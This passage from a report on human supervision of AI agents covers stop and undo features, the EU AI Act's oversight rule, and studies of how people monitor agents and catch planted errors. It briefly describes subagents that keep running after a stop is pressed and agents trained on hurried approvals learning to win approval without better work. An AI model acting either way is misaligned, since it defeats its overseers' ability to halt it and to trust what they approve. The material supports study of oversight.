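Finally, the user needs a way to undo what the agent has done. Stopping an agent halfway can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it, for instance if only half of the museum's customers have received a notice of new prices. The software should list every action since a chosen time, mark the ones it can reverse and restore the earlier files. It should also keep the stopped machine as it was, so that someone can find out what went wrong.

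Users can test much of this themselves. The museum's manager could give a Teammate a harmless job that requires three more agents, each writing the current time to its own file every minute. If any file is still growing after she presses stop, pressing it doesn't stop every agent. She could check the next day whether the job has restarted.

### The EU's requirement for human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these abilities a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which people must be able to oversee effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system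 with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

This goes further than a live desktop, because a person who can only watch can't reverse or halt anything. Requiring a safe state also addresses the work that a sudden stop can leave half-finished. But Article 14 doesn't mention subagents. A company could argue that its stop button complies because it halts the lead agent, though the system hasn't really halted if other agents are still working.

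The requirement applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. It doesn't cover a Teammate that checks a museum's bills, but it probably would cover one that ranked the museum's job applicants. A customer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of its provider.

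The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

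## Studies of people supervising agents at work

A stop button required by law is useful only if someone notices when to press it. Researchers have begun to study what people do with the views and controls that agents provide. Most of the studies are small, and nearly all involve one agent at a time.

### What people do while an agent works

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study by the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. They asked each person to describe their last two or three waits for an agent.

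Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the traces hard to follow, and watching them often felt like a waste of time. One engineer said he regularly failed to notice when a run had finished, even though he was watching for it.

Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. At least six people did both, so the two habits don't divide the supervisors into two types.

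People find it hard to work on something else while an agent runs, partly because they don't know how long the run will take. One participant said it could finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Someone who switches to another task keeps wondering whether the agent has finished or needs an answer, so the other task never gets their full attention. Pu and colleagues tried having a model predict the length of each wait, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use.

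### Pointing out decisions the user never made

A short request leaves many decisions to the agent. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's chat that points out these decisions while the agent works. A small, fast model reads the conversation, the trace and the unfinished work, then creates two kinds of cards. Decision cards show choices the agent made that the user hadn't specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. Explore cards suggest directions the user might want to take. Users can discuss either kind with Sidecar, but it can't change the work, so they have to send instructions to the agent themselves.

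Sixteen people who regularly used agents each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without, in a balanced order. Eight made short promotional videos, and eight built small web tools with a coding agent. The researchers deliberately kept the tasks vague and told participants to spend their time waiting for the agent as they normally would. Typical waits lasted a little over a minute with or without Sidecar. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

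| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Felt their attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
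| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants noticed a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. One said that with Sidecar he could see what kind of game the agent was building and step in, but without it he found out only when he saw the finished screen. Catching an unwanted decision early saves more rework on a long run.

However, the mental demand on participants doubled. Some of the extra effort went into thinking about the task, which they welcomed, but they also had to interpret the suggestions and relate them to the agent's work. One participant was still following up a suggestion when the next one appeared, and felt caught in a loop. Which decisions are useful to list also depends on the reader. A designer was shown cards about an algorithm she had been happy to leave to the agent, when she would have liked to know where it got its fonts and spacing.

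The experiment doesn't show how much the decision cards contributed, because participants received them together with the chat and the explore cards. The time measure also understates distraction, since a person who picked up her phone while the agent's tab was open counted as present. Five participants said novelty had contributed to their interest.

People stayed closer to the work when they used Sidecar, which may or may not make them better at finding mistakes. The researchers did not plant errors and count how many the participants caught. Many participants looked at Sidecar instead of the agent's code, so they relied on a small model to pick out the important decisions.

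### Showing the paths an agent did not take

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), mostly at the University of Washington, address the same problem after the run in *Agentic Path Maps*. In their example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent returns the price for state residents, which the teacher confirms on the aquarium's website. At the door, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because some of the children live out of state. The trace would have shown which price the agent chose, but the teacher didn't know that residency mattered.

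A path map shows the user several reasonable ways of doing the task, with the result of each. In the museum's vendor comparison, last year's ticket sales could include or exclude free tickets for members. If the cheapest vendor changes with that choice, the manager needs to know, and only she can say which count is right.

The researchers tested the idea on data analysis, where reasonable choices of method can lead to opposite conclusions. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether size affects who wins fights between capuchin monkeys. Experts had already defined a set of reasonable analyses for both questions, and an agent called DataVoyager carried them out.

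For one question, a participant saw a single analysis. For the other, she saw three or nine side by side, in a grid that showed which choices led to which result. She gave her best estimate of the answer before and after. The researchers then calculated how far the displayed result had moved her:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 16 has given the result a weight of 0.6. The weight is 0 if she ignores the result and 1 if she adopts it.

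Participants who saw several analyses gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41, and their final estimates were closer to the median of the nine results. They spent 138 seconds longer on the display. On nine-point scales, they rated the material 0.67 points more complex and the presentation 0.41 points harder to deal with. Their ratings of useful mental effort were only 0.18 higher, which could be due to chance. Nine analyses seemed to bring little more benefit than three, though the group was too small to be sure.

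The design favored the path maps because the single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose extreme results to find out whether people would anchor on them. In ordinary use, an agent will often report something nearer the middle, and seeing the alternatives would then make less difference. The experiment also had no correct answer to compare with, so it shows that people relied less on one result but not whether their judgment improved. If most of the nine analyses shared a bad assumption, the median would be wrong too.

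When describing what they would do next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative method, and ten more said in general terms that they would change the method. This is troubling for anyone who relies on reviewing finished work, because a full record of a run doesn't help much if reviewers can't think of what the agent might have done instead.

The researchers did not measure how much computation it takes to produce the alternatives, and some tasks don't allow an agent to try several. For example, an agent could compare vendors under three definitions of ticket sales, but it shouldn't send three different emails to see which one gets the best reply.

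### How many planted errors people catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in a study of 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant received six short programming tasks, and a coding agent wrote the code for each. Two tasks had correct code, two had code with a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and two had code with a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the tests but broke a stated requirement. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

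Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The next table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two further defects were fixed without a targeted check, one of them by someone who read and edited the code directly.

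In one task, a billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the bug, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The most common failure was running only irrelevant checks, and few people failed because they checked nothing.

Participants were also usually confident when they had failed. After 34 of the 43 failures with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did extra checks just as often as before, but targeted them better. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Their confidence hardly changed.

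A visible failure may sharpen attention for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference needs confirmation. If it holds, failures will do less to keep people alert as agents become more reliable.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

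These rates apply to short exercises with particular defects. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not a general rate for how often people catch an agent's mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues also note that participants had little at stake, and one said she would have checked more if the task had been serious.

### Approving and interrupting in ordinary use

Researchers can plant errors in laboratory studies, but these studies last about an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of millions of interactions with its models, many of them in Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval.

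New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, an online collection of notes, while the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

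Anthropic takes these figures as a sign that, as people gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something looks wrong. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) summarizes the recommendations for policymakers, which are to make sure that people can intervene and to avoid rigid controls.

Approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop reading them, strengthens the case for this. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. At that rate, the museum's manager would refuse only three or four of the 50 or so requests she would get if she had to approve every tool call.

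But an approval rate doesn't measure fatigue. Suppose 7% of requests should be refused. A user who reads every request and refuses exactly those has a 93% approval rate, but so does a user who refuses 7% of requests at random and therefore approves 93% of the bad ones. The usage log can't distinguish these users because it doesn't record which requests were bad.

The rise in interruptions is ambiguous too. A new user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she seldom needs to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent. Experienced users may therefore interrupt more often but catch the same number of mistakes, or fewer. Users also sometimes interrupt for reasons other than errors, such as adding a new requirement. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, so they may have differed from the average new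 user from the start.

Anthropic also reports that the average number of interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models or less attentive staff could explain the decline.

Careful people can look idle in activity logs. In the planted-error study, participants were not typing for 62% of their time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. Neither typing rate nor the amount of cursor movement distinguished success from failure.

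### The argument that agents weaken their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. A supervisor needs to know what the agent is doing, judge it critically and understand the work well enough to take over. People keep these abilities through practice, and they get less of it when an agent does the work. Current products make the problem worse by sending supervisors long traces and frequent requests for approval. As a result, supervisors are least prepared when something unusual happens, which is when they are most needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

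Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, in which developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents. If a tired supervisor approves any plan that reads smoothly, training on her approvals rewards smooth plans, which are easier to approve without thought. The agent may then become better at getting approval without becoming better at the work, even if nobody intends this.

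The evidence on how people supervise automated systems comes from several fields and varies in strength. Research on earlier kinds of automation has found that people monitor reliable systems less closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with developers in July and August 2025, who tended to assume that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anyone who relied on tests in this way would have missed the silent defects in the planted-error study.

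The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It includes people's own reports that they think less or that their skills are declining, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study measured connectivity during the task, which doesn't show that people lost an ability, and writing an essay with help is different from supervising an agent.

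"Degradation" here also covers fatigue, complacency and loss of skill. Fatigue passes after a rest. Complacency comes from a long run of successes and may end when the agent visibly fails. Lost skill returns only with practice, and may not return at all. Reasonable evidence supports fatigue and complacency, and only loss of skill would make human oversight fail permanently.

To reduce fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts, and grouping related actions so that a person reviews them together. To counter complacency, they suggest asking the supervisor questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change her mind, and planting known errors to see whether she catches them. To preserve skill, they want people to do some of the work regularly without AI. They also propose that the person who approves a result should not benefit from its approval.

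Another remedy is to have users record their own view before they see the agent's. In the University of Washington experiment, every participant gave an estimate first, but those who then saw one extreme analysis still moved toward it. Recording an estimate evidently didn't remove the effect. It may have reduced it, but the experiment had no group that skipped this step for comparison.

Some remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how long a supervisor spends on each review is workplace surveillance. A supervisor who knows about the tracking can also leave a page open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company that adds such features could lose customers to one that doesn't.

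The three consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The planted-error study gives the objection some support, since people did much better after seeing their results. In ordinary work, though, supervisors who miss an error often never find out, so they have less to learn from.

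### Paying attention where it matters

The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that attention is limited, and spending less of it on a reliable agent can be sensible. A check is worth making if

pdL > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal it, L the loss this would prevent, and c the cost of checking. Suppose the manager's time is worth $30 an hour, and a careful check catches nine errors in ten. If one page visit in 1,000 is a mistake that costs $5, checking a visit saves less than half a cent on average, while ten seconds of her time cost about eight cents. If one email in 20 contains an error that would cost the museum $200, a check saves $9 and takes perhaps a minute, or 50 cents. She should ignore the page visits and read every email. On this view, the experienced Claude Code users are not neglecting their work when they approve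 most actions automatically and interrupt a few.

Before their main study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users and heard similar reasoning. People checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the tool had already proved reliable, and some did so deliberately. The researchers agree that delegating routine work can be appropriate.

This is difficult because a person has to estimate p and L before deciding whether to look. In their experiment, people who missed defects were usually confident, so they had presumably estimated p too low. They had little reason to suspect anything, because the code looked plausible and the tests had passed. Selective attention works only if dangerous actions stand out. Emails and payments are easy to spot, and software can stop them with a fixed rule, but a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet is hard to notice.

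Both sides can explain why experienced users approve more and interrupt more, so more figures of that kind won't settle the question. It would take data that link each intervention to whether the action was wrong. Let H be the share of harmful actions a person stops and F the share of harmless ones she stops by mistake. Psychologists measure how well someone tells the two apart with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

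where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A new user who stops 60% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones scores about 1.1. An experienced user who stops 50% and 5% scores about 1.6. She misses more harmful actions, but she has become better at telling them apart and has merely grown more reluctant to interrupt. If the experienced user's score were lower instead, that would suggest she had lost some of her ability to judge.

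A good experiment would follow the same people for several months. Researchers would randomly assign them to approve each of the agent's actions or to monitor it, since people who choose automatic approval may differ from those who don't. They would plant errors of known severity, with safeguards so that missed errors did no damage. At the start and end, participants would do some of the work without an agent, as would a comparison group that never used one.

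If selective attention is sensible, people should keep catching serious errors while they let more of the trivial ones pass, and their unaided work should hold up. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people should miss more of the serious errors as well, and their unaided work should get worse compared with the group that had no agent. Programmers who still write code could also keep their skill while others lose it.

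### From one agent to several

Hardly any of this evidence comes from systems in which several agents work together, and no study here observed people supervising models from several companies on the same task. Sidecar's participants each supervised one agent while a second model commented on it. The path-map participants read finished analyses and never supervised a run. The planted-error study used one coding agent. Claude Code can start subagents, but Anthropic's figures on approval and interruption describe users' sessions and turns as a whole, and all the models are Anthropic's. The twelve-person study of Magentic-UI involved a team of agents, but they ran on one company's models.

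Some of the findings probably also apply to supervising several agents, because they concern the person rather than the agent. Someone who can't think of an alternative to one agent's method is unlikely to think of alternatives to five agents' methods. There is also no reason to expect people's confidence to be better founded when they have more to check.

The main difference is likely to be the amount of material. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which offers an analytical framework but no measurements of its own, warns that activity grows with the number of agents until human review becomes automatic, and that this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Sidecar produced 112 cards in 63 waits, or nearly two per wait, and some participants already found that tiring. At the same rate per agent, a rough estimate for the museum's five agents is nine cards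 in a wait of little more than a minute.

Path maps would grow even faster. If each of the five agents makes three choices with two options each, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible paths. Software would have to pick the few that change the result, and the manager would have to trust its selection. She might still miss the choice that mattered, because it can be in a message between agents, which a view of one agent's desktop would not show.

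Supervisors also learn from experience which mistakes a given agent tends to make. A programmer who knows that her agent often leaves out refunds will test for them. If a system assigns each part of the work to a different company's model and changes the assignments as new models appear, she can't learn these tendencies unless the interface shows which model did what. Pu and colleagues found that four of their 16 participants already ran several agents at once in their own work, and one described keeping track of them by "skipping between conversations".
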